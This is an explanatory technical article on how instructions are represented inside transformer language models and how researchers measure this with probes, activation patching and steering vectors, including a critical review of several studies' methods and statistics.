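# How post-training turns instructions into internal control signals in language models, and how researchers measure them

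## Post-training, activations and what counts as a control state

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the network only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This produces a base model. They then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on instructions, preferences or rewards.

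When a user types "Answer in Spanish: what is a tide?", the model writes its reply one token at a time, and the request for Spanish has to affect every token, even those hundreds of tokens later. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, stay fixed during a conversation. Whatever makes one reply come out in Spanish and another in English must therefore lie in the activations, the temporary numbers that the network computes from the text it is given. Measuring and altering activations requires access to the network's internals, so most of the published evidence comes from open models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

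### One prompt through a transformer

Before the prompt's seven words reach the network, software puts them into a chat template, a fixed format in which special tokens mark each message as coming from the system, the user or the assistant. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the formatted text ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn and cues the model to write an answer. Base models have no such format and continue whatever text the user supplies.

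A tokenizer then cuts the formatted text into tokens, and the network looks up a vector for each one. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, which runs through the layers of the network (the usual architecture is the transformer). For a sense of scale, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes an open model, Gaperon, with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer adds to the stream twice, once from its attention module and once from a small feed-forward network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, with h(ℓ) for the stream after layer ℓ and m(ℓ) for its value halfway through that layer:

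m(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = m(ℓ) + MLP(m(ℓ))

Because both steps are additions, the stream at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything earlier components have added. This lets researchers study what a single component contributed and add a vector from outside.

The MLP works on each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes three vectors for every position: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at all positions up to and including that one, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and writes the weighted sum of the values into the current position's stream:

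weight of position s for position t = softmax over s of (query(t) · key(s) / √d)

where d is the length of the key. A mask blocks later positions. Information from "Spanish" can thus flow forward to "tide" and on to the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and never backward.

After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for each entry in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and a decoding rule either picks the most probable token or samples one at random from those probabilities. The final position is a natural place to look for an instruction because it is the only one with access to the entire input. When the model generates the first token of the reply, that position is the end of the chat template.

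Suppose the rule picks "La" as the first token of "La marea es...". The network now processes "La" as a new position. It doesn't need to process the prompt again, because earlier positions can't attend to the new token and so their activations don't change. Inference software therefore uses a key-value cache. Hugging Face's *Caching* explains that this cache stores the keys and values of past tokens at every layer. The network uses the query for "La" to read from these stored keys and values. Sebastian Raschka's *kv cache* points out that past queries are usually not cached, since later tokens don't use them. The cache saves computation but gives the model no information that a full recomputation would lack.

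*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) distinguishes two easily confused axes of a model's computation. Along the depth axis, a vector passes through the layers and changes at each one. Along the generation axis, the model repeats that pass for each new token, with its earlier output fixed. Each pass starts from the current token's embedding rather than from a vector carried over from the previous token. At "marea", for example, the stream starts from the embedding of "marea", and information about the request for Spanish can reach it only through attention.

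### What post-training does

In Lambert's example, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with more questions about capitals, since lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers usually address this first with supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts with good responses, put them into the chat template and train the model to predict the responses. The training objective is still next-token prediction, but the loss excludes the prompt tokens. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 used about 10,000 examples at this stage, and Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million.

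Preference optimisation uses comparisons in which a person or another model marks which of two responses to a prompt is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these comparisons to train a reward model that gives each response a single score. They then train the language model to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In both methods the training signal applies to the whole response, whereas supervised fine-tuning corrects the model token by token.

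Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the judge of quality with a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. The model produces attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Tülu 3 used about 10,000 prompts for this stage. The stage has since grown a great deal, and in several 2026 recipes developers use it to train a set of specialist models, then distil them into one. An "instruct" model in an experiment may have been through one of these stages or many rounds of all of them, so a difference between it and its base model may not come from instruction data.

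All of these methods grade text and don't specify how the network should represent an instruction internally. Two models could in principle follow instructions equally well through different internal mechanisms, so researchers have to measure what post-training does inside a network.

### Four tools for measuring it

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. For the running example they would record h at the end of many prompts, half of which ask for Spanish, and fit

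ŷ = g(W·h + b)

where W and b are learned and g turns the result into a prediction. If the probe does well on new prompts, the activations contain information that separates the two groups. They may contain it without any later layer using it. The probe may also have latched onto something that merely goes along with the request, such as the word "Spanish", which occurs just as well in "Translate this Spanish poem into English". A common safeguard is a control task: train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how much of its accuracy survives. Failure is hard to interpret too, because the property may be there in a form that a simple probe cannot read. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a critical review of the method, adds that researchers have to decide beforehand which property to look for.

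A second approach needs no training. Researchers take the same questions with and without the instruction, and subtract the average activations at one layer and position:

v = mean(h with instruction) − mean(h without instruction)

This is the difference-in-means direction. Subtracting the means should cancel whatever the two sets share, such as the topic of tides, but it keeps every other difference between them. For example, a prompt with an instruction is also longer than one without, and contains a command. Any two sets of prompts yield some v, so its existence proves nothing. Projecting a new activation onto v gives a reading of how strongly the direction is present, with the same weakness as a probe's reading. Barez and colleagues also warn that even when a direction works, the network may also represent the concept in other forms.

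Steering puts the direction to a causal test. While the model generates, researchers replace the activation at some layer with

h' = h + a·v

where a sets the strength. If a plain question about tides now gets an answer in Spanish, then adding v is enough, in that setting, to produce the behaviour. This falls short of showing that the model takes the same route when a user asks for Spanish. The added vector can disturb several features at once, or push the output through a pathway that ordinary prompts leave idle. A direction from one set of prompts may also fail on another. The reverse experiment removes the component of h along v and looks for damage. When no damage appears, redundancy is a live explanation, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

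Activation patching uses activations that the model itself produced. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, sets it out as three runs. One run processes the source prompt, and researchers save its activations. Another processes a target prompt that differs in a single respect. A third run processes the target prompt again, with the activation at one layer and position overwritten by the saved one. The measure of interest is

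effect = M(patched run) − M(unpatched target run)

where M could be the logit of "La" minus the logit of "The". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of copying matters. Copying from the run with the instruction into the run without it tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. The answers can disagree. If two components each suffice to trigger Spanish, knocking out either one changes nothing, although restoring either one works. If the model needs both, the pattern reverses.

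Patching also traces only the difference between the two prompts in a pair. Comparing "Answer in Spanish" with "Answer in French" locates the choice of language. Comparing "Answer in Spanish" with the bare question locates everything that changes when an instruction is present. Neither result shows what happens on prompts that weren't tested.

### The definition of a control state

None of these tools alone can establish that a model holds an instruction and acts on it. It helps to fix what would count. A control state, as a working term, is internal activity that meets four requirements:

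1. It represents the instruction. One can tell from the activity which instruction is in force, also when the wording changes, and can tell a request for Spanish from a mere mention of it.
2. Changing it changes the output as instructed. Inserting it produces Spanish, and removing it or swapping it for the French counterpart has the matching effect.
3. It is specific to that instruction. An intervention that brings out Spanish while also shortening the reply and muddling the facts about tides has touched something broader.
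4. It lasts as long as the instruction applies.

Probes and directions give evidence about representation, while steering and patching give evidence about effects on behaviour. Testing specificity also requires measuring behaviours that should not change. Barez and colleagues propose a specificity score that divides the size of the effect on the target behaviour by the sum of the effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. The definition of a control state does not specify its form, which could be a direction in one layer or activity spread over many heads and positions. One candidate is an instruction vector, a set of activations at the end of an instruction that is enough to restore the task when copied elsewhere. The copying test alone does not show how long the state lasts.

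Instructions differ in how long they apply. "Answer in Spanish" applies to every token, while "Begin with a greeting" applies only to the first few. "End with a question" has no visible effect until the last sentence, but the model must have access to it by then.

A control state must last, so researchers need evidence both that it was formed and that it was maintained. It is formed if it exists when the response begins, and maintained if it still affects later tokens. Patching at the final token of the prompt can show that a state was formed, but not what drives the two-hundredth token. A reply that stays in Spanish throughout does not show that the state was maintained either, because the behaviour can continue after the state that started it is gone.

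### Three carriers of an instruction

Once the model has written "La marea es el ascenso y descenso", information about the request for Spanish can reach its next-token prediction from three places.

One is the prompt, whose keys and values stay in the cache, where every new token can attend to them directly. They do not decay, but they make up a smaller share of the context as the reply grows. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes the prompt as competing with the generated text for attention.

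Later tokens can also draw on the states cached at earlier response tokens. When the network processed "marea", it could attend to the prompt, so the activations it computed there may include something like "this reply is in Spanish". Later tokens can read that information without going back to the prompt. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why such states might be useful later. In pre-caching, the model has learned to compute things at one token because they help at future ones. In the breadcrumbs account, it computes only what the current prediction needs, and that happens to help later predictions as well.

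The remaining carrier is the text already written. Seven Spanish words are strong evidence that the eighth will be Spanish, and even a base model that had never seen the instruction would probably continue in Spanish. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) describes outputs and internal states as becoming coupled over the course of generation, because each output token joins the context from which the network computes its later states.

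This coupling makes it hard to establish that a control state is maintained. A probe that detects Spanish at the two-hundredth token may be detecting a preserved instruction or only the language of the preceding words. Blocking attention to the prompt partway through the reply is of limited help. If the reply continues in Spanish, the model no longer needed to attend to the prompt at that point, but it could still be relying on cached response states computed while the prompt was visible, or on the Spanish text itself. Similarly, steering the model toward Spanish during only the first few tokens can produce an entirely Spanish reply because the first few words were Spanish.

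Researchers can hold the text constant with teacher forcing, which means feeding the model a fixed reply instead of letting it write its own. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) use this as a control in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*. Two runs process the same reply tokens and differ only in the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of the conversation. Any difference between their internal states must therefore come from the prompt or from states computed under it. The design doesn't separate these two sources, and researchers still have to choose the fixed text. If the prompt asks for Spanish, for example, a Spanish reply already contains the effect of the instruction, while an English one makes the model continue from several sentences that violate it.

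The choice of instruction matters as much as the method. An instruction to reply in a particular language is close to the worst case, because every word of the reply reveals the instruction. "Do not mention the moon" would be a better test, because a paragraph on tides that has left out the moon so far looks much like one that has not reached it yet. If the model keeps avoiding the word where an uninstructed run on the same text would use it, the written text is unlikely to be what carries the instruction.

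## How a model condenses an instruction into a few internal vectors

Patching experiments suggest that a few vectors can carry an instruction, rather than activations spread across all the tokens and layers of the prompt. Copying these vectors from one run into another can make the model perform the same task, even when the second prompt never mentions it. Researchers first found such vectors for tasks given by example, and later for written instructions.

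### From examples to instructions

A model that receives "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" will usually continue with "Yellow", though nothing in the prompt names the task. This is called in-context learning. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether the model condenses the examples into one vector at the final arrow. The state at that arrow may also contain information about corn, so they computed it with a dummy query such as "Plum" in place of "Corn". They saved the residual stream at a middle layer, which they called a task vector, and patched it into a run that contained only "Corn →". Across 18 tasks and seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, the patched runs kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models reached with the examples. Without examples or patch, the models reached only 10–20%. The task vector also overrode conflicting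 examples in the prompt. When the examples changed verbs from present to past tense but the vector came from a gerund task, the model produced the right gerund 95% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar vector to particular attention heads. They shuffled the answers in the examples to make the task unrecognisable. Then they set one head at a time to its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads that raised this probability most. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, adding the sum from ten heads to the residual stream raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5% over six tasks. The vector had much less effect when added in late layers. If it raised the answer's logit directly,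 it should still work there, so Todd and colleagues concluded that it triggers further nonlinear computation.

Neither experiment involved an instruction. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) adapted the head-scoring method to instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". It replaced the shuffled examples with text of similar length and probability that gives no information about the task. The resulting vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Instructions can therefore produce transferable vectors too, but mostly through different heads. Of the 20 highest-scoring heads for each kind of prompt, instructions and examples shared seven in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. The instruction heads also had lower causal scores, which suggests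 that the model spreads this work over more components. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one. In some models, adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the gain comes from a stronger intervention rather than from complementary information.

Whether researchers find a shared internal representation of a task depends a good deal on how they pick the heads. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) selected heads whose outputs name the task when translated into vocabulary items. For "The capital city of Japan is", one such head gives "cities". On average, 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and examples in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Patching them recovered 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task, so they are only part of the mechanism. The criterion is also generous,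 since a head qualifies if one of its top ten words fits the task on a tenth of the prompts. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) similarly reports that the top 20 heads by causal effect hardly overlap with the top 20 that encode a concept the same way across prompt formats. A low overlap like the one Davidson and colleagues found thus doesn't rule out a shared representation elsewhere in the network.

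### Patching the end of the instruction

Task vectors and function vectors both come from the last token before the answer, where the model has already processed the query. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied the last token of the instruction, which comes before the query. If the prompt is "Given an adjective, state its antonym." followed by an adjective, that token is the full stop. They call the model's states at that token instruction vectors.

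The experiments used OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, each in three versions: the base model, the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the checkpoint after DPO. There were eight tasks. Four of them form two pairs, in which the query stays the same and the instruction changes. In one pair, the model gives either the comparative or the antonym of an adjective. In the other, it gives an animal's typical colour or says whether the animal can fly. The remaining four tasks come from BIG-bench: judging the interpretation of a metaphor, deciding whether an indirect reply means yes or no, counting objects, and picking the sarcastic one of two statements.

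In their patching experiment, the source prompt contains the instruction and the query, and the target prompt contains a meaningless filler token and the same query. At layer ℓ, the researchers overwrite the filler's residual stream with the one from the last instruction token:

h(ℓ, filler) ← h(ℓ, last instruction token)

Later tokens can then attend to this one position, but the rest of the instruction is missing. Bigoulaeva and colleagues measured the change in the correct answer's logit and reciprocal rank. They rely more on the reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the answer's place in the model's ordering of all tokens. An answer in first place scores 1, and one in fiftieth place scores 0.02.

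The researchers patched single layers and pairs of layers. The largest gains clustered at particular layers, and the best pairs often combined an early layer with a later one. To see how the models arrange instructions internally, they also generated 200 paraphrases of each instruction and trained a linear probe to tell the tasks apart. The probe was more than 98% accurate for every task in both base and post-trained models, so post-training doesn't create this separation. But the probe may be detecting little more than vocabulary, because most paraphrases of an instruction about flying will contain "fly" or a related word.

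### When two layers do more than their sum

The central claim of *Patches of Nonlinearity* is that instruction vectors are superadditive. If f is the effect of a patch, then for two layers i and j

f(i and j together) > f(i) + f(j)

Patching two layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of patching each alone. Suppose a patch at layer 3 supplies a signal a = 1 to later tokens, and a patch at layer 8 supplies b = 1. One unit at the answer position adds 4 · max(0, a + b − 1) to the answer's logit. Either patch alone contributes 4 · max(0, 0) = 0, while the two together contribute 4. A researcher who patched one layer at a time would conclude that neither layer mattered. Heimersheim and Nanda call this arrangement an AND gate. The signals combine by addition, and only the unit that receives them is nonlinear. Superadditivity is therefore compatible with linear encoding of the instruction,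 and it would not be surprising in a network full of such units.

When researchers patch layers 3 and 8 at the same position, the layer 8 patch overwrites any effect the layer 3 patch had there. The layer 3 patch can therefore contribute to the combined effect only through information that attention copied from that position to other tokens between the two layers.

Reciprocal rank can also make additive effects look superadditive, because it changes little until the answer nears the top. Suppose the correct answer starts at rank 100 with a logit of 10. Of the 99 tokens above it, 50 have logits between 10 and 12, and 49 have logits between 12 and 14. Each of two patches adds 2 to the answer's logit and doesn't change the other tokens' logits. Together they add 4, so their effects on the logit are additive. After one patch the answer is at rank 50, a gain of 1/50 − 1/100 = 0.01 in reciprocal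 rank. After both it is at rank 1, a gain of 0.99, which is about fifty times the sum of the separate gains.

The choice of metric also affects results in experiments on factual recall. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that in GPT-2 XL, the last token of the subject stood out by a ratio of 4.33 when measured by probability but only 1.22 when measured by logit difference.

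The logit results are therefore the better test of superadditivity, although Bigoulaeva and colleagues point out that a state with a large norm can raise the logits of all tokens at once. The opposite seems to happen in the 1B base model. On antonyms, every configuration of one or two layers lowered the answer's logit by at least 5.42, yet the best pair raised its mean reciprocal rank by 0.16, so the logits of competing tokens must often have fallen even further. Measuring the difference between the answer's logit and a competitor's would have avoided this problem.

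The published tables list the ten best configurations for each model and task. They often include single layers as well as pairs, so readers can check the inequality on averages. If a single layer is missing from a list, its score can't exceed the tenth entry's score.

| Model and task | Measure | First layer alone | Second layer alone | Sum | Both layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B base, can fly (layers 4, 8) | reciprocal rank | at most 0.05 | at most 0.05 | at most 0.10 | 0.17 |
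| 1B base, animal colour (6, 14) | logit | 0.55 | at most 0.37 | at most 0.92 | 1.15 |
| 1B SFT, sarcasm (13, 14) | logit | 0.19 | −0.05 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 1B DPO, antonym (0, 3) | reciprocal rank | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 1B base, indirect replies (0, 1) | logit | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.91 | 1.02 |
| 7B DPO, can fly (0, 1) | logit | 4.05 | 3.44 | 7.49 | 4.41 |
| 1B base, antonym (3, 5) | logit | −5.42 | −6.17 | −11.59 | −6.29 |

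The first three rows are superadditive, and two of them are measured in logits, so the effect isn't purely an artefact of ranking. The next three fall well short of the sum of the individual effects. Neighbouring layers contain much of the same information, and patching the second adds little to the first. In the last row, patching both layers is worse than patching either one, and the row satisfies the inequality only because −6.29 is greater than −11.59.

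Bigoulaeva and colleagues nevertheless report that the inequality holds significantly for all models and tasks. They checked it on each sample, recorded a 1 or a 0 and ran a t-test, which gave t-values around −1,000 and p-values near 10⁻²⁰⁰. These values fit a test of the 0/1 outcomes against a mean of 50, as if someone had entered 50 per cent as the number 50. With 100 samples, half of which pass, such a test gives

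t = (0.5 − 50) / (0.5025 / √100) ≈ −985

and with 99 passes it gives −4,901. Both numbers appear in the tables. A share of passes lies between 0 and 1, so it will always differ enormously from 50, and these tests can't show superadditivity.

The t-values imply roughly how often the inequality held. For the 1B base model on the flying task, it held in about 57 of 100 samples for layers 4 and 8 and about 88 for layers 5 and 8. On object counting, it held in about one sample for layers 3 and 4. These counts overstate the support for superadditivity because the test counted ties as passes. On several tasks, patching the final layer of the 1B models has no effect, so any pair that includes this layer ties with the other layer alone and passes. Some pairs of layers do work better together, but the data don't support superadditivity as a general property of instruction vectors.

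### Do the vectors select later circuits?

If components interact in this way, patching them one by one can miss how the model uses an instruction. Bigoulaeva and colleagues therefore devised a method that changes nothing in the network. For one given input, the attention weights are known numbers, and so is the set of active units in each MLP. With a ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, the MLP can be written as

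W₂ · max(0, W₁x) = W₂ D W₁x

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for the rest. Layer normalisation allows a similar substitution. Each layer then becomes a sum of linear maps, and the whole forward pass a sum of paths. One path might start at the full stop, pass through an attention head in layer 2 to the last token, and continue through an MLP to the output.

There are too many paths to list, so at each head the researchers followed only the k most attended tokens, starting with k = 1. They multiplied the maps along each path to get its contribution to every token's logit, and kept the paths whose contributions put the correct answer among the top 100 tokens. Even so, this took so much computation that they ran it only on the 1B models.

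These paths usually started at the last instruction token more often than at other tokens. The flying task was an exception. Its instruction was "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." More paths started at the full stop after the first sentence, where the request is already complete. For antonyms, the token just before the final full stop was the most common starting point when k was greater than 1.

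Bigoulaeva and colleagues then recorded which attention heads the paths pass through. They describe the early layers as nearly identical across tasks and the later ones as different, and conclude that instruction vectors act as circuit selectors: a common early mechanism forms the vector, which then determines the route through the later layers. The similarity table in their main text doesn't test this. It compares k = 1 with k = 2 on the same task, which shows how far the result depends on a setting of the method. Only tables in the appendix compare tasks with each other, and they cover just one pair, comparatives and antonyms. They give the number of heads active in both tasks divided by the number active in at least one:

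| Checkpoint (1B) | k | Layers 0–2 | Layers 6–9 | Layers 10–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| SFT | 1 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| DPO | 1 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Base | 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| SFT | 2 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| DPO | 2 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The early layers are indeed more alike across the tasks than the later ones. But the base model shows this contrast too, and at k = 2 its last layers differ between the tasks more than those of either post-trained checkpoint. This is hard to reconcile with the further claim that instruction tuning is needed to give the vectors their selecting role. The later differences also shrink as k grows, at least after post-training; in the DPO model, the overlap in layers 6–9 rises from 0.29 to 0.70.

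The filter also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because it keeps only paths that promote the correct answer, and the two tasks have different answers. For "cold", the comparative is "colder" and the antonym is "hot". Paths that favour one word needn't favour the other, so the surviving heads could differ even if the instruction vector played no part in selecting them. A direct test would put the comparative vector into an antonym prompt and check whether the later heads change accordingly. Path tracing doesn't intervene in this way, and its linear maps hold only near the input that produced them.

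Yang and colleagues provide better causal evidence that a task signal acts on later components. They took prompts on which the model had failed and replaced the outputs of the task-naming heads with scaled-up averages from successful prompts. More of the later heads that retrieve facts then favoured the right answer, and those heads contributed more to its logit. When the task is to name the company that makes a given car, for example, the task signal would favour the manufacturer over the film in which the car appeared. This looks more like adjusting a common set of heads than switching between separate circuits. The tasks were simple enough to describe in a single word.

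### Eager or just in time

Bigoulaeva and colleagues describe instruction processing as eager, meaning that the model builds a representation of the task before it reaches the query. In just-in-time processing, the model would instead work out the task with the query or after it. Part of the eager claim is true by construction, because the attention mask prevents the state at the end of the instruction from depending on the later query. Hendel and colleagues needed a dummy query to get this independence, but here the order of the prompt guarantees it. The probe's accuracy adds little support because it doesn't show that the model uses the state. The claim gains support if this state is sufficient to lead the model to the right answer without the rest of the instruction.

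Models condense an instruction into a few internal vectors only in part. On the four contrasting tasks, the best pair of layers in each 1B checkpoint raised the mean reciprocal rank by between 0.04 and 0.17. For comparison, moving an answer from far down the list to tenth place raises its reciprocal rank by about 0.10, and moving it to first place raises it by nearly 1. On the four BIG-bench tasks, the 1B SFT model showed no measurable gain in rank, although its answer logit on metaphors rose by up to 3.16. The state at the end of the instruction clearly contains something the model can use, but these results don't show that it contains enough to replace the instruction.

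In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models several worked examples in a question-and-answer format, then copied ("patched") the internal states at different tokens into prompts without examples. Patching the state at the colon just before the answer usually transferred the task well. Patching other formatting tokens, including those before the query, into their counterparts transferred almost nothing. Yet a linear decoder could identify the task from nearly all of these tokens once the prompt had shown one complete example. Task information was therefore available throughout, but a state that could drive the answer formed mostly just before the answer. When a prompt called for several different tasks in a row, the vector at the colon typically supported only the first. Representations of later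 tasks appeared at the commas before their answers, though patching those commas alone didn't fully restore the tasks.

The two findings are compatible. Li and colleagues used examples, from which the model has to infer the task, while an instruction states it. They also patched one layer at a time and counted only exact answers. Many of the gains at the end of an instruction would probably count as zero on that measure, because an answer that rises from hundredth to tenth place is still wrong. Some of their results also suggest that usable information is present before the query. Moving the state from the colon before the query to the colon before the answer partly restored the task.

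Both sets of results fit a two-step process in which the model stores a partial representation of the task where the instruction ends (the "eager" step), then combines it with the query just before answering (the "just in time" step). To confirm this, researchers would need to patch both positions in one experiment, using the same model, instructions and accuracy measure.

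## Reproducing an instruction's effect by adding a vector

Patching copies activations from one prompt into another run. Researchers can instead average activations over many prompts to get a single direction for an instruction, then add that direction to the model's activations while it answers requests that don't include the instruction.

### A vector from paired prompts

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, tried this with constraints such as "answer using lowercase letters only". They used the instruction-tuned versions of Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. For each constraint they paired two versions of the same request, for example "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with and without a demand for valid JSON. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt,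 usually the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Then they computed the difference-in-means direction v and scaled it to length one:

u = v / ‖v‖

For format constraints, a formula sets the strength of the intervention separately at each token:

c = z̄ − h·u

h' = h + c·u

z̄ is the average projection onto u in prompts that contain the instruction. If z̄ is 8 and the current token has a projection of 3, then c is 5. If the token has a projection of 9, c is −1. After the intervention, every token has the same projection, z̄. Stolfo and colleagues made this change at a single layer, at all token positions and throughout the reply.

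To choose the layer, the researchers generated replies to held-out requests and counted how many complied. Steering can also ruin the text, for example by making it repetitive. Repetitive text is very easy to predict, so they used GPT-2, a small older model, to measure how predictable the replies were, and discarded any layer whose replies were suspiciously predictable. They chose the remaining layer with the highest compliance, or didn't steer at all if no layer beat the unsteered model. For Phi-3 without written instructions, this rule left five of the twelve format constraints, including JSON, and six of the nineteen languages unsteered.

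To check whether the last token carries the instruction, Stolfo and colleagues compared Phi-3's activations at that token using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Two different requests produced more similar activations when both asked for quotation marks around the reply than when neither contained an instruction. The effect was stronger for Urdu, where two different requests that both asked for Urdu produced more similar activations than the same request with and without the Urdu instruction. The activation at that token therefore depended more on the instruction than on the topic.

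Prompts that share an instruction also share some wording, and both contain a command. Comparing pairs with different instructions would show how much of the similarity comes from these shared features. A two-dimensional map of the individual difference vectors partly provides this comparison. The vectors for lowercase, JSON and "no commas" form separate clusters, while those for a prescribed closing sentence are scattered.

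### Format, length and words

The main tests used IFEval, a benchmark of constraints that a program can check. Without a written constraint, about 10% of replies met the format constraints by accident, for example by containing no commas. Steering alone raised this to about 30%. The written instruction alone achieved between 60% and 90%, depending on the model, and adding the vector to it brought a noticeable further gain in two of the four models. On average, the vectors therefore reproduce only part of the written instruction's effect. Upper and lower case constraints are an exception, since Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B followed them more often with steering alone than with the written instruction alone.

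To control length, Stolfo and colleagues built a conciseness vector from prompts such as "Be concise" and varied its strength by hand. Phi-3's plot for a film was 324 words long without steering, 81 at strength 20 and 23 at strength 40. At strength 20 the vector also helped the model obey "at most n sentences" for every n from one to five. The vector contains no number, but it can still help because shorter replies are more likely to meet any upper limit. For exact sentence counts, they built a separate vector for each number, which significantly improved results in four of five cases.

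A vector for "include this word", built from only 20 requests, made the word appear more often, but the vector for "do not use this word" often promoted the forbidden word. The vector for avoiding "books" translated into the vocabulary items "books", "Books" and "book". To exclude a word, subtracting the inclusion vector worked better than adding the exclusion vector. Given a written ban, the model presumably combines this representation of the word with other information about avoiding it, which a single averaged vector can lose.

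Averaging also fails when the content of an instruction differs in every example. One IFEval constraint requires the reply to end with an exact sentence, such as "Hope you agree with me" in one prompt and "Is there anything else I can help with?" in the next. The average can represent at most a general request for a closing phrase. Some other vectors had too strong an effect. For example, the vector for a title in angle brackets sometimes made the model write strings of opening brackets. Overall, steering lowered the quality of the replies about as much as adding the written instruction did.

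### Why one feature is not enough

Sparse autoencoders can break a difference-in-means vector into features, which are directions that ideally each represent one concept. Researchers train these networks to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of tens of thousands.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, used such features to steer Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models towards translation, summarising and the use of a keyword. They phrased each instruction in six ways, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, so that the method wouldn't latch onto particular words. Over 800 pairs of prompts they counted how often the instruction switched each feature on, and then added the k most responsive features:

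h' = h + α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ + … + αₖfₖ

where f is a feature's direction and α its average activation in prompts with the instruction.

For translation into French, adding a single feature never worked, even one that responds strongly to text about translation. Accuracy stayed near zero with up to five features, peaked at fifteen and then declined. He et al. conclude that an instruction consists of several concepts, and add that autoencoders tend to split one concept into many features. The size of the intervention may also explain the result. Each feature is added at its own average strength, so fifteen features usually push the activation further than one does, and the experiment does not separate this effect from that of adding more concepts.

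At the peak, about 25% of replies followed the instruction completely, while "loose" accuracy reached about 70%. The loose measure also counts replies that contain keywords from the instruction without carrying it out. One steered reply to a keyword task read, "To Include Sunday in text, please provide more information." Another introduced a summary but did not include one.

The choice of layer may explain these partial successes. He and colleagues steered at the last layer. When they moved one layer earlier, loose accuracy fell from 64% to 33%, and steering at still earlier layers produced repetitive text. After the last layer, the model does little more than turn the vector into scores for output tokens, so features added there can promote words like "French" and "translation" but can't trigger the computation that a translation needs. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors, by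 contrast, lose most of their effect in late layers.

### Where to read the vector

Stolfo and colleagues took their activations from the end of the prompt, before any reply existed. Many other researchers average over the tokens of finished responses, for example to build persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, compared these choices while keeping the way they added the vector fixed. They used three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of target: mentioning a given thing such as coffee, adopting a style or persona, refusing, and giving nonsensical answers. A reply counted as a success if it showed the target behaviour and remained readable. These are the average success rates:

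| Source text | Last token | Mean over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Each score is the best over many combinations of layer and strength, so the absolute numbers are too high. But the best and worst options kept their order when Ye and colleagues chose the settings on separate questions, and the last token of the prompt still scored higher than the average over answers.

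Activations at the last token of the prompt can't reflect the text of the reply, because the model hasn't written any of it yet. Activations averaged over the tokens of a Spanish answer also reflect its vocabulary, tone and language, which the same text would produce even if no one had asked for Spanish. This average, which Ye and colleagues call a mixed state, may therefore capture the style of the text rather than the instruction. It can still be useful for steering towards a style, since processing each token in that style also prepares the model to write the next one.

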